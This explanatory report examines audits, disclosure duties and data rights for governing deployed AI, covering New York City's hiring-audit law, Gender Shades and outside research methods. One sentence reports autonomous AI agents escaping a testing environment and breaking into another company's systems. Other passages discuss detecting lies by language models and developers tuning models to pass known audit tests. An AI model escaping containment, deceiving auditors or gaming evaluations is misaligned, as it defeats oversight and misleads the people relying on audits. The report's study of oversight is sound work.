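# Audits, transparency duties and data rights as tools for governing deployed AI: what they can and cannot achieve

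## What audits, disclosure duties and data rights are meant to do

Audits, disclosure duties and data rights are ways for people outside a company or public agency to find out how its artificial intelligence (AI) systems behave in use. These systems score loan applications, rank job candidates, pick posts for social media feeds and answer questions from the public. Often one organisation, the developer, builds the system and another, the deployer, uses it on people, though a large technology company may well be both.

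These instruments are needed because the people affected by an AI system can see much less of it than the organization using it. An applicant whom a bank turns down for a loan sees only that decision. She cannot compare it with other applicants' results, examine the data behind the model, or apply again with one detail changed. The bank can do all of that, but it has reasons to keep what it learns to itself. A bad result can lead to lawsuits, the model may be a trade secret, and the records contain other customers' private details. Some of these reasons are legitimate. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) notes that even an outsider who can only send a model queries may be able to extract its training data or train a copy of it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a less legitimate reason at the companies that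 train the most capable models, where the people who must decide whether a model is too risky to release are also competing for speed and market position, and safety teams come under pressure to sign off early.

Voluntary disclosure remains incomplete. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies that build large general-purpose models each year, reported an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of that drop may reflect changes in the criteria between the two editions. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, attributes current practice mainly to how much each company chooses to disclose, with little industry-wide incentive to share or withhold information.

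### The instruments

In an audit, an examiner checks a system or organisation against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. In a first-party audit, the developer examines its own work, such as when a company's AI ethics team tests a product before launch. In a second-party audit, the examiner is a customer or contractor with a stake in the result, such as a city that tests a facial recognition product for bias before buying it. In a third-party audit, the examiner is an independent outsider, such as the US Food and Drug Administration when it checks a medical AI tool before it reaches the market.

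Writers do not use labels such as "third-party" and "internal" consistently. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the human rights assessment of Facebook's entry into Myanmar as an example of third-party auditing, although Facebook itself engaged a non-profit organisation to do it. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) reserves "third-party" for organisations with no contract with the developer, which would make the same assessment second-party. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) goes further and classes any auditor under contract to the company or body being audited as "internal", including the "independent auditors" that the European Union's Digital Services Act requires. A reader therefore learns little from the label "third-party" on a report without also knowing who chose the auditor and who paid.

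A disclosure duty obliges a company to publish or report certain facts whether or not anybody asks. California's SB 53, for example, requires developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents". The reach of such a duty depends on its definitions. Autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but this did not trigger mandatory reporting. Goyal and colleagues explain that this is because the Californian law defines incidents narrowly around death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

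Researcher access rights let qualified outsiders obtain data that a company would otherwise keep private. Under the Digital Services Act, a researcher approved by a national regulator can request non-public data from a very large platform, for example to study what it recommends to teenagers. Individual data rights belong to the person a decision is about. If a lender's software refuses someone a loan, Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles them to meaningful information about the logic involved.

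These instruments serve different purposes, and one is a poor substitute for another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sorts them by user: technical documentation is for regulators and auditors, an explanation of one decision is for the affected person and whoever judges her complaint, and aggregate outcomes are for the public and policymakers. An explanation of one refusal can be accurate without showing whether the lender refuses one ethnic group more often than another. Published approval rates for each group would show that pattern, but they would not help an applicant whose income somebody typed in wrongly.

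### What the examiner gets to see

The standard terms for an auditor's access come from software testing, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adapted them to AI. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training, and its activations, which are the intermediate values it computes for each answer. It also lets the auditor retrain the model slightly to check for dormant abilities. Grey-box access covers the range in between, such as seeing the probabilities behind each output. Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model, including training data, documents, logs, internal test results and the staff who built it, and an auditor can have plenty of it without access to the weights.

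An auditor with black-box access to a loan model can submit two applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. White-box access helps the auditor trace which inputs change the score. Only an auditor with outside-the-box access would learn that the training data consist of past decisions by loan officers who followed no consistent rule.

How much access an audit needs is disputed. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access, because it yields evidence about the specific system under audit, works for any system design, and shows how the system would behave in practice. Casper and colleagues reply, in effect, that there are far too many possible inputs to try, and that a developer who knows the tests can change the model's answers on them without fixing the underlying flaw. The results also reflect behavior in practice only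 if the company gives the auditor the same model that its customers use.

Newer experiments suggest that the right level of access depends on the question. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied each auditor's size, how much of a model it could see and how many queries it could make. More queries and a larger auditor improved estimates of the gap between two groups' average results, but seeing the model's internals barely helped. Access mattered more than the number of queries when the task was to detect a developer who reports the model's answer to a different input. An auditor that saw only yes-or-no predictions did no better than a coin toss, however many queries it had. Both tests used small artificial classifiers, so the exact figures may not carry over to commercial systems.

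The researchers also tested whether an auditor could detect lies by four large language models. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, an auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no view of the internals averaged 0.90, while one with 100 transcripts and access to a single internal layer averaged 0.92. With full access and all the data, the score reached 0.99, but it fell to 0.67 on kinds of lie that the auditor had not trained on. An access rule written for discrimination audits would give too little access to someone examining a model for deception, and even generous access helps less than the best scores suggest.

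### The accountability chain

For any of these instruments to change a system, five conditions must be met. The rule must apply to the system (coverage). The examiner must be able to see what matters (access) and must test for the right thing in the right way (measurement). The finding must reach somebody who can act on it (report), and it must lead to something that the company would rather avoid or that forces it to change (consequence). Raji and colleagues arrived at a similar list after surveying audit schemes in fields from finance to nursing homes, though they list the auditor's independence separately. In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) uses three elements, which he finds already in the Magna Carta of 1215: a forum can request information, discuss it with the party responsible, and impose a sanction, which for the barons was military force. Kun holds that there is no accountability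 without a sanction.

In a hypothetical case, a lender uses a model to score applications for personal loans, and the model gives weight to the average default rate in the applicant's postcode. The lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 420 of 1,000 from group B. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, so group B's is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70. The postcode variable causes most of the gap.

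Suppose a law requires yearly audits of "automated credit decisions". The lender avoids coverage by having a clerk confirm each score with a click and declaring the decisions human, so it commissions no audit.

Suppose the legislature closes that loophole. The audit can still fail for lack of access if the lender gives the auditor a test copy of the model in which the postcode field always holds the same value, so that matched applications from the two groups get equal results. Even with the real model and the real records, measurement can go wrong. Suppose the lender also makes car loans, where it approves 2,400 of 3,000 applicants from each group, and the auditor pools the two products. Group A's approval rate becomes 3,000 out of 4,000, or 75%, and group B's becomes 2,820 out of 4,000, or 70.5%. The ratio is now 0.94, which looks acceptable.

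A more careful auditor separates the products and finds the 0.70. Her report goes to the lender's lawyers under a confidentiality agreement, while the lender mentions on its website that an audit took place. Or the report is public, but no regulator can fine the lender, no applicant can use the finding in court, and dropping the variable would cost money, so the lender keeps it. In every version, the next 1,000 applicants from group B fare exactly as the last 1,000 did. Excellent work at one link does not make up for a missing one. If each of the five links held four times in five, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

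Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and also looked at audits by journalists, regulators, law firms and others. They concluded that only some of these audits led to the accountability the auditors sought. *No One to Blame* (2026), which draws on interviews to study why nobody ends up answering for an AI system, suggests that the critical bottleneck is enforcing consequences.

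Unlike the invented lender, a real one, Earnest, faced consequences. In July 2025 the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced, in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, that Earnest would pay $2.5 million to resolve allegations against it. According to the office, Earnest had never tested its models for unequal effects on different groups and had sent out inaccurate refusal notices. The office also said that Earnest used the average default rate of an applicant's college as a variable, which penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often. If the allegations are right, both the company's own checks and the applicants' right to an explanation failed. Earnest agreed to drop the variable and report regularly on its compliance. A law enforcement agency brought about these changes by applying ordinary consumer protection and lending law.

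### Finding faults, deterring them, and giving grounds for trust

People who call for audits often want different things from them. One aim is to find faults so that they can be fixed, and an audit with this aim is worthwhile if it finds even one real fault. The auditor does best to search where she already suspects trouble, and telling the engineers privately may be enough. Brundage and colleagues cite cases in which government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems in models before release and the developers then addressed them.

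Deterrence works before an audit takes place, when a manager who expects one changes the system. Kun takes this point from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who observed that officials adjust their policies when they anticipate a bad verdict. Deterrence requires a penalty that the company finds credible and tests that it cannot rehearse. It also makes audit results hard to interpret, because an audit that finds no faults may have deterred them or missed them.

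Giving the public grounds for trust is the most demanding of these aims, because a clean result then has to be good evidence that nothing serious is wrong. Readers need to know which problems the auditor would have caught if they existed, what she could see, and what she took on the company's word. These determine the assurance level, the degree of confidence that the conclusion deserves. Building trust is the declared purpose of audits in finance. The *Investor Bulletin* (2025) from the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of American public companies, describes the audit as a way to build trust by establishing, with a high level of certainty, whether accounts are free of material misstatement.

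An audit can produce trust without doing much to find faults, which critics call "audit washing". In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) examined five audits by forensic laboratories of software that matches a suspect's DNA to a crime scene sample. All five could pass as compliant with the profession's standard. Its drafters had wanted laboratories to restrict the software's use wherever testing showed it to fail, but the laboratories avoided describing errors as failures in their reports and set no such limits. At least one federal court has nevertheless treated a program's compliance with the standard as a reason to admit its results as evidence.

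### From account books and house-hunting to algorithms

The trust-building audit comes from accountancy. After the crash of 1929, the US Congress debated whether government auditors should check public companies' accounts, but settled for auditors hired by the companies. *Independent Oversight of the Auditing Profession*, a 2007 speech by a member of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, recounts an exchange from the hearings. The accountants' representative said that his profession audited the companies' controllers. A senator asked, "Who audits you?" and he replied, "Our conscience." By 1938, managers at the drug company McKesson & Robbins had hidden their thefts by overstating inventory and unpaid customer bills by about $20 million. The auditors missed the fraud mainly because they had not checked the inventory or confirmed the bills with customers. In their defence, they said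 management had told them to skip some of those checks. Congress put auditors under independent inspection only after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

The other ancestor is the field test for discrimination. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, trace it to American civic groups of the 1940s and 1950s, which had no civil rights statutes to invoke and used evidence to persuade. By the 1960s fair housing groups were sending out pairs of testers, alike in income and background but different in race, to ask about the same home. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) extended the method nationwide in 1977. For HUD's *Measuring Racial Discrimination in American Housing Markets* (1979), 300 Black and 300 white home-seekers answered newspaper advertisements in 40 metropolitan areas. A later HUD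 report, *Housing Discrimination Study Replication 1991* (1991), calls such testers "auditors". In the 2012 round, estate agents told Black buyers about 17 percent fewer homes than equally qualified white buyers. The method cannot test final lending decisions because, as HUD's *Paired Testing and the Housing Discrimination Studies* (2014) explains, testers may not lawfully put false information in a loan application.

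Researchers then began using invented résumés instead of human testers. In one well-known experiment they answered more than 1,300 job advertisements, and the fictitious Black applicants got markedly fewer calls back than white ones with the same qualifications. According to *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (2023), courts have accepted classic studies of this kind as legal despite the deception involved. In 2014 the communication scholar Christian Sandvig and colleagues proposed testing algorithms in the same way, using volunteers who share what a platform shows them or programs that pose as users.

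The meaning of "audit" has since broadened. Vecchione and colleagues found people applying "algorithmic audit" to almost any empirical study of an algorithm, including measurements of accuracy. The word also covers two rather different relationships with the company being examined. Accountants work under contract, read the books and sign an opinion, while people testing for housing discrimination arrive unannounced and see only how the agent treats them. New York City's law on automated hiring tools, in force from July 2023, combined the two approaches by requiring employers to obtain an audit that measures bias.

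## Bias audits required by law: New York City's hiring rule

New York City was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). Under *Local Law 144 of 2021* (New York City Council, 2021), an employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen job applicants or staff seeking promotion only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. The employer must also notify applicants who live in the city. These duties fall on employers, although most rent their hiring software from vendors. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection revised its draft rules twice after hearing from employers, vendors and advocacy groups, and began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

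### Which tools count, and who may audit them

The law covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation by machine learning, statistical modelling or similar methods, if the employer uses the result to "substantially assist or replace" its own discretion. The department's rules define that phrase narrowly, so an employer needs an audit only if it relies on the software's output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses the output to overrule conclusions it reached by other means, such as a recruiter's judgement.

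A bank that chooses whom to interview by giving a software score 40% of the weight, and work experience and a written test 30% each, needs an audit. If it changes the weights to one third each, it no longer needs one, even though it runs the same software on the same applicants and nobody outside can see the change. In ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law*, a lawyer says several clients put their audits aside after the final rules of April 2023 changed the definition of covered software, because they believed their recruiters were involved enough to keep their software outside the law. The law protects only people who have applied for a specific job, so it also leaves out software that searches old résumés or picks people to invite to apply.

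The auditor must not have helped to build, sell or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a material financial interest in either. Either company may still hire and pay the auditor. The city keeps no list of approved auditors, and the rules do not give auditors any particular access to the software. An auditor can do everything the rules require with a table of applicants and outcomes, but auditors have told researchers that even the data they needed were hard to get.

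### Selection rates, scoring rates and the four-fifths rule

If the tool decides who moves forward, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who advance. If the tool gives scores, she calculates the scoring rate, the share of the group who score above the median of the whole sample. As in the loan example, she then divides each group's rate by the highest to get its impact ratio. She calculates ratios for the two sexes, seven racial and ethnic groups, and the fourteen combinations of sex and race, which makes 23 in a full audit. She may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, if she explains why and still reports the group's size and rate.

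Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. That is exactly the threshold in the four-fifths rule, a guideline of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). Under this rule, a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate is generally evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring practice disadvantages one group, intentionally or not. The EEOC has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb". A ratio below 0.8 does not prove unlawful discrimination, and an employer whose ratio is above 0.8 can still be sued.

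The ratio also does not reflect the size of the sample. If the tool had advanced 5 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women, the ratio would again be 0.8, but advancing one more woman would have raised it to 1.0. If the tool had advanced 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, advancing one more woman would have raised the ratio only to 0.82.

The scoring rate has a different weakness, because few employers advance everyone who scores above the median. If a tool scores 100 men and 100 women and puts 50 of each in the top half, the impact ratio is 1.0, which indicates parity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates, and 16 of them are men, women advance at a quarter of the men's rate. The required audit would not show this disparity.

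Missing information about applicants can distort the result just as badly. In the earlier example, 50 men and 40 women advanced. If another 50 applicants had not stated their sex and 5 of them had advanced, the rules would exclude all 50 from the calculation, and the published ratio would remain 0.8. If all 50 were women, the women's true selection rate would be 45 / 150 = 0.3 and their impact ratio 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. If all 50 were men, the men's rate would fall to 55 / 150, or about 0.37, and the men would become the less selected group, with a ratio of 0.92. The department forbids auditors to fill such gaps with software that guesses an applicant's sex or race.

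Readers of the published audit know even less, because the rules require the auditor to state how many people were in the unknown group but not how many of them advanced. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, therefore calculate the widest possible range for the ratio. In the example, if all 50 were women and none advanced, the women's ratio would be (40 / 150) / 0.5 = 0.53. If all 50 were women and all advanced, it would be (90 / 150) / 0.5 = 1.2. So a published ratio of 0.8 could mean anything from a severe disadvantage for women to an advantage.

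### What employers must publish, and what happens if the numbers are bad

The employer must post the summary on the jobs section of its website and keep it there for six months after it last uses the tool. The summary includes the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the rates and ratios, and the date the employer began using the tool. The employer must also give applicants ten business days' notice, including which qualifications the tool assesses and how to ask for a different selection process, though it does not have to offer one.

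The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year and note that the law gives applicants no new right to sue.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.3 and keeps using the tool has complied fully. The department's rules include an example of a correct audit, for an imaginary tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". The ratio is 0.47 for white men and 0.33 for Asian women, and the example includes no instruction to change anything. Federal, state and city discrimination laws still apply, but other agencies enforce those. The law's designers relied on indirect pressure. They expected applicants to avoid employers with bad ratios, and employers to buy fairer tools for fear of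 losing applicants or being sued.

### Searching for the audits

That pressure depends on people finding the audits. In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues asked 155 students at Cornell University to look for audits as a job seeker would. The researchers drew a random sample of 391 employers from a list mostly of companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on two job sites. The researchers then checked what the students had found and wrote to employers to ask about anything the search had missed.

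The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. Students who found nothing had typically clicked through 17 to 19 pages before time ran out. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

According to the researchers, the roughly 95% of employers for which they found no posted audit were not necessarily breaking the law. Such an employer may not use a hiring tool of this kind, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the law's definition. It may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have notified applicants by email, posted the report where it is hard to find, or commissioned an audit and kept the results private. Only some of these cases are violations, and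 outsiders cannot tell which case applies to a given employer, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' letters, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and nobody outside those companies could check.

Some employers probably held back bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. Yet in interviews for a companion study, people who work in the auditing industry said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, score below 0.8, and several audit firms had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the study began, though possibly because it had stopped using the tool. Employers have a reason to withhold low ratios, since a fine under Local Law 144 is small compared with the cost of a federal discrimination case, and a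 published ratio of 0.6 would help the plaintiff. The evidence is indirect, because no outsider has seen the withheld audits, but it suggests that the published ones make hiring software look fairer than it is.

### What the published audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues tried to collect every audit published under the law between July 2023 and early November 2024. After hundreds of hours of searching, they had found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations. Those organisations included about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. An industry report found that more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applications. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap between the two figures is another case of null compliance and does not measure how many companies broke the rules.

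The researchers found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits, always in a comparison by race or by race and sex together. This result is closer than it looks to the earlier study's nine low ratios among 386 (2.3%), because a full audit contains 23 ratios. If 2.3% of ratios were low and fell at random, about four in ten full audits would contain at least one. An employer can truthfully claim that nearly all its ratios are above 0.8 while one group of applicants does badly.

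Missing demographic data were a larger problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Using the worst-case calculation described above, the researchers found that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. That calculation assumes that every unknown applicant belonged to the group in question, which the researchers consider unlikely. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. These results show that many of the reassuring ratios depend on applicants whose race or sex the auditor did not know, but they do not measure how many tools discriminate.

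Some audits were not based on real hiring data. The rules allow "test data" when an employer has too few past applicants for a statistically meaningful audit, and the department has set no requirements for that data. About 16% of the reports used test data. In one, the auditor had produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores will show little difference between groups, even if the tool treats real applicants unequally. Another report used test data in which every group had the same selection rate.

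Even when an audit uses real data, the data may come from other companies' hiring. An employer may post an audit that pools records from many companies using the same tool, even for dissimilar jobs, provided the employer has contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. The researchers found apparently identical results in reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted for tools from the vendor HireVue, and could not tell how much of the data came from each company. As with the lender who pooled car loans with personal loans, combining the data can hide an unfair result at one company.

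Readers also could not easily follow a tool over time. Employers often replaced the old audit with the new year's audit at the same web address. One report disappeared before the researchers had saved a copy. They could match only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 with a report from 2024, although the law requires a new audit every year for as long as the tool is in use. In 86% of the audits, they could not find the date the employer began using the tool, which the rules require employers to publish.

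Companies nevertheless drew strong conclusions from these documents. One vendor claimed its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards, including in audits where it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

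### How the city enforced the law

Several of these faults were plain breaches that a regulator could have found without an on-site inspection. The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 report. According to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department reviewed the audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. City officials had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

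Otherwise, the department waited for complaints. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's telephone line for complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Complaints are also hard to make because the department asks for the name and type of the tool, which an applicant will rarely know if her employer has broken the law by not telling her about it. Wright and colleagues, writing in 2024, had not heard of any complaints, and Gerchick and colleagues, a year later, knew of no enforcement action.

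The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It agreed to route complaints properly, train its staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview companies and watch their tools in operation. The department also has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine set out an AI strategy in October 2026 that emphasises enforcing existing laws. In *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), the New York City Council ordered a study of how hiring and other algorithmic tools affect employees.

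*Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that by November 2026 the department had more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. It is predicting enforcement, and its advice does not show that employers have begun to comply. A better sign would be more audits on employers' websites, especially from companies that had posted nothing before.

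### When an audit meets the standard and still falls short

Stricter enforcement would hold employers to the rules as written, but an audit based on random scores may satisfy those rules. The DNA software audits that Jin and colleagues studied have the same problem. They complied with the rules but were inadequate, even though nobody disputes that audits are required in that field. The software calculates a likelihood ratio, which expresses how much better the evidence fits one account of whose DNA is in the sample than another. The ratio is less reliable when, for example, the sample mixes several people's DNA or contains very little of it. It also depends on the analyst's estimate of how many people contributed to the sample. Before using the software in casework, a laboratory must therefore test it and establish the range of samples for which it works acceptably.

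The profession's standard, ASB 018, published in 2020, sets out how to do this. The researchers worked out what its drafters wanted from each stage of an audit and found shortfalls at every stage. The drafters wanted laboratories to test the whole process, including the people, but the laboratories mostly tested only the software. The reports also left out details that outsiders would need to check the work, as the drafters had intended. The researchers blame undefined terms and vague verbs such as "consider" and "address", which let a laboratory comply with little or no testing. Their sample was small, at five reports, and they judged the laboratories only by their documents.

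New York's rules have a different flaw. They specify the division exactly but set few requirements for the numbers that go into it, so an auditor can calculate correctly from worthless data. Another difference is that judges can use a DNA audit when deciding whether to admit the software's results as evidence, and a limit in the audit can settle the matter. In two federal cases, *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, courts excluded the results because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratory had tested. By contrast, no official has to look at a hiring audit before an employer starts rejecting people with the tool.

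### How much better drafting could repair

The best argument for Local Law 144 is that it made employers publish figures they previously had no duty to publish. Without the posted audits, the researchers who exposed the random scores and the missing applicants could not have done so. They have since released the results of all 116 audits as an open dataset. Wright and colleagues criticize the law but also credit it with making employers measure their tools and ask whether they need them. One company told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City. It is unknown whether its applicants are better off, because human recruiters may be more or less biased than the software, and no law makes employers publish human recruiters' selection rates.

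Defenders can also argue that many of the faults lie in the wording, which a legislature could correct. Wright and colleagues would define a covered tool by its purpose, so that any software that scores or ranks applicants needs an audit, however much weight the employer gives it. This would close the loophole the bank used, but it would also require audits of some tools that hardly matter. Gerchick and colleagues would have employers send their audits to the city in a standard format, to be published on one website that keeps old versions. They would also require auditors to calculate the effect of missing data, explain how they pooled records, and measure disparities at every point in the range of scores. A New York State Senate bill would extend assessments beyond race and sex to every group protected by the state's discrimination law.

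Redrafting the law would not fix its other faults. Many applicants will still decline to state their race or sex, and a law can at most require auditors to disclose the resulting uncertainty. The incentive to hide bad results is even harder to address. Wright and colleagues suggest a minimum impact ratio, even an arbitrary one, which would at least force employers to act on a bad audit. But a minimum would also give employers more reason to choose flattering data or supply the auditor with falsified answers. Another option is to shield employers who publish from lawsuits based on what they publish, but a city cannot waive federal law, and no federal agency has offered such protection. In Illinois, by contrast, an employer cannot comply with the law just by publishing a bad result and continuing as before. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), amendments to the state's Human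 Rights Act in force since January 2026 require notice to workers and prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions.

Gerchick and colleagues also propose requiring employers to register a compliant audit with the city before using a tool, which would help with both secrecy and enforcement. The department would then have a list of the tools in use, which it now lacks, and could pursue employers missing from the list without waiting for a rejected applicant to work out what had happened.

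## Investigations by outside researchers and what they changed

The researchers who found random scores in New York's hiring audits had no legal right to employers' data and read public websites instead. Most independent investigators of AI systems work under similar limits and have developed several ways to get evidence without the company's help.

### Ways to audit a system from outside

The most direct method is black-box testing. An auditor might buy ordinary access to a face-analysis service, submit photographs of people whose sex and skin tone she knows, and count the mistakes for each group. She controls the inputs, and anyone with the same photographs can repeat the test. But customers may submit quite different photographs, and she learns nothing about how they use the results.

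Some systems show each user something different, so auditors write programs that pose as users. In a 2015 experiment, Amit Datta and colleagues found that Google showed simulated women fewer advertisements for high-paying jobs than simulated men. Because the simulated users differed only in their declared sex, the experiment is good evidence that sex affected which advertisements they saw. It could not show whether Google's software or the advertisers' choices caused the difference. Simulated users also lack a real account's years of history.

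Scraping, or collecting public pages in bulk, shows what a system produces for everyone. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of algorithm audits, describes a study that compared Google's image search results with US statistics and found that the results consistently underrepresented women. Scraping works well for search results and public profiles, but it cannot reveal decisions that leave no public trace, such as a refused loan.

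Auditors can also ask people affected by a system to donate data. Volunteers may install a browser extension that records what a platform shows them, or request their own records from a company and share them with the auditors. Donated data come from real users, but people who believe a system has wronged them are more likely to volunteer, so the sample may exaggerate the problem.

Freedom-of-information requests avoid that bias because an agency's records cover everyone it dealt with. The Canary (2024) reported on a Guardian investigation of software that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions used to find suspicious housing benefit claims. Figures released under freedom-of-information law showed that two thirds of the claims flagged as potentially high risk over three years were legitimate. More than 200,000 people had faced needless investigations.

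That figure does not show whether the software was worse than the alternative. If one claim in ten were wrong overall, checking flagged claims would still find errors more than three times as often as checking at random. An overall error rate also does not show which groups the software wrongly flagged most. Freedom-of-information requests can produce only the records an agency keeps and agrees to release. The laws behind them generally do not cover private companies, though the Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to some platform data.

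### Gender Shades

The best-known outside audit is *Gender Shades*, published in 2018, in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses whether a face belongs to a man or a woman. They assembled photographs of parliamentarians from six countries, with a better balance of sexes and skin tones than existing collections, and ran them through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++). According to MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades* project page, the products misclassified between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Microsoft's product misclassified 0.0% of lighter-skinned men, and IBM's misclassified 0.3%.

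The researchers had sent the companies the paper in December 2017 without naming any of them, and published the names in February 2018. IBM released a new version 66 days after getting the paper, and Microsoft and Megvii took about six months. *Actionable Auditing* (Buolamwini and Raji, 2019) repeated the test on all three products in August 2018 and added two companies that the original study had not named, Amazon and Kairos. In the table, the gap is the difference between a product's highest and lowest error rates across the groups.

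| Company | Named in 2018? | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |

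The three named companies improved quickly and by a large margin, mostly for darker-skinned women, whose error rate fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos are not a reliable control group, so comparing them with the named companies does not show how much of the improvement the audit caused. Nobody had tested those two products in 2017, so they may have been improving as well, from a worse start. The researchers did not assign companies to the two groups at random, and they added Kairos partly because it had publicly engaged with *Gender Shades*, so it had some exposure to the study. The named companies might also have released better versions that year without the audit.

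Amazon's later results support the view that naming companies matters. The 2019 follow-up named Amazon, which then updated its product. *Saving Face* (2020) tested several products on photographs of celebrities and found a gap of only 0.50 points at Amazon, against 19.10 points at Clarifai, which the earlier audits had not covered. Because the celebrity photographs were a different test, the difference between 0.50 and the earlier 31.4 does not measure Amazon's progress. Still, this was the second time that a company was named and the company's gap on the named task was small soon afterwards.

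The improvement may not have extended much beyond that task. *Saving Face* found large disparities when the same companies' software performed other tasks, and suggests that outside audits may encourage companies to fix only what the auditor publicly measures. Guessing a person's sex is also less consequential than deciding whether two photographs show the same person, as police do to identify suspects. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms in 2019, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm.

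A company can also choose a favourable way to count. IBM repeated the *Gender Shades* test on the new version of its software and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Buolamwini and Raji measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers to which the software assigned at least 99% confidence. Outsiders can no longer settle such disputes with the original photographs because the Algorithmic Justice League has stopped distributing them, citing European privacy law (*Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*).

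### The Dutch student grant checks

Microsoft and IBM sold their software to anyone, so auditors could buy access. A government agency's fraud software is harder to access because the people it selects never see their scores. Between 2012 and 2023, DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, scored students to decide whom to check for fraudulently collecting the higher grant for living away from home while still living with their parents.

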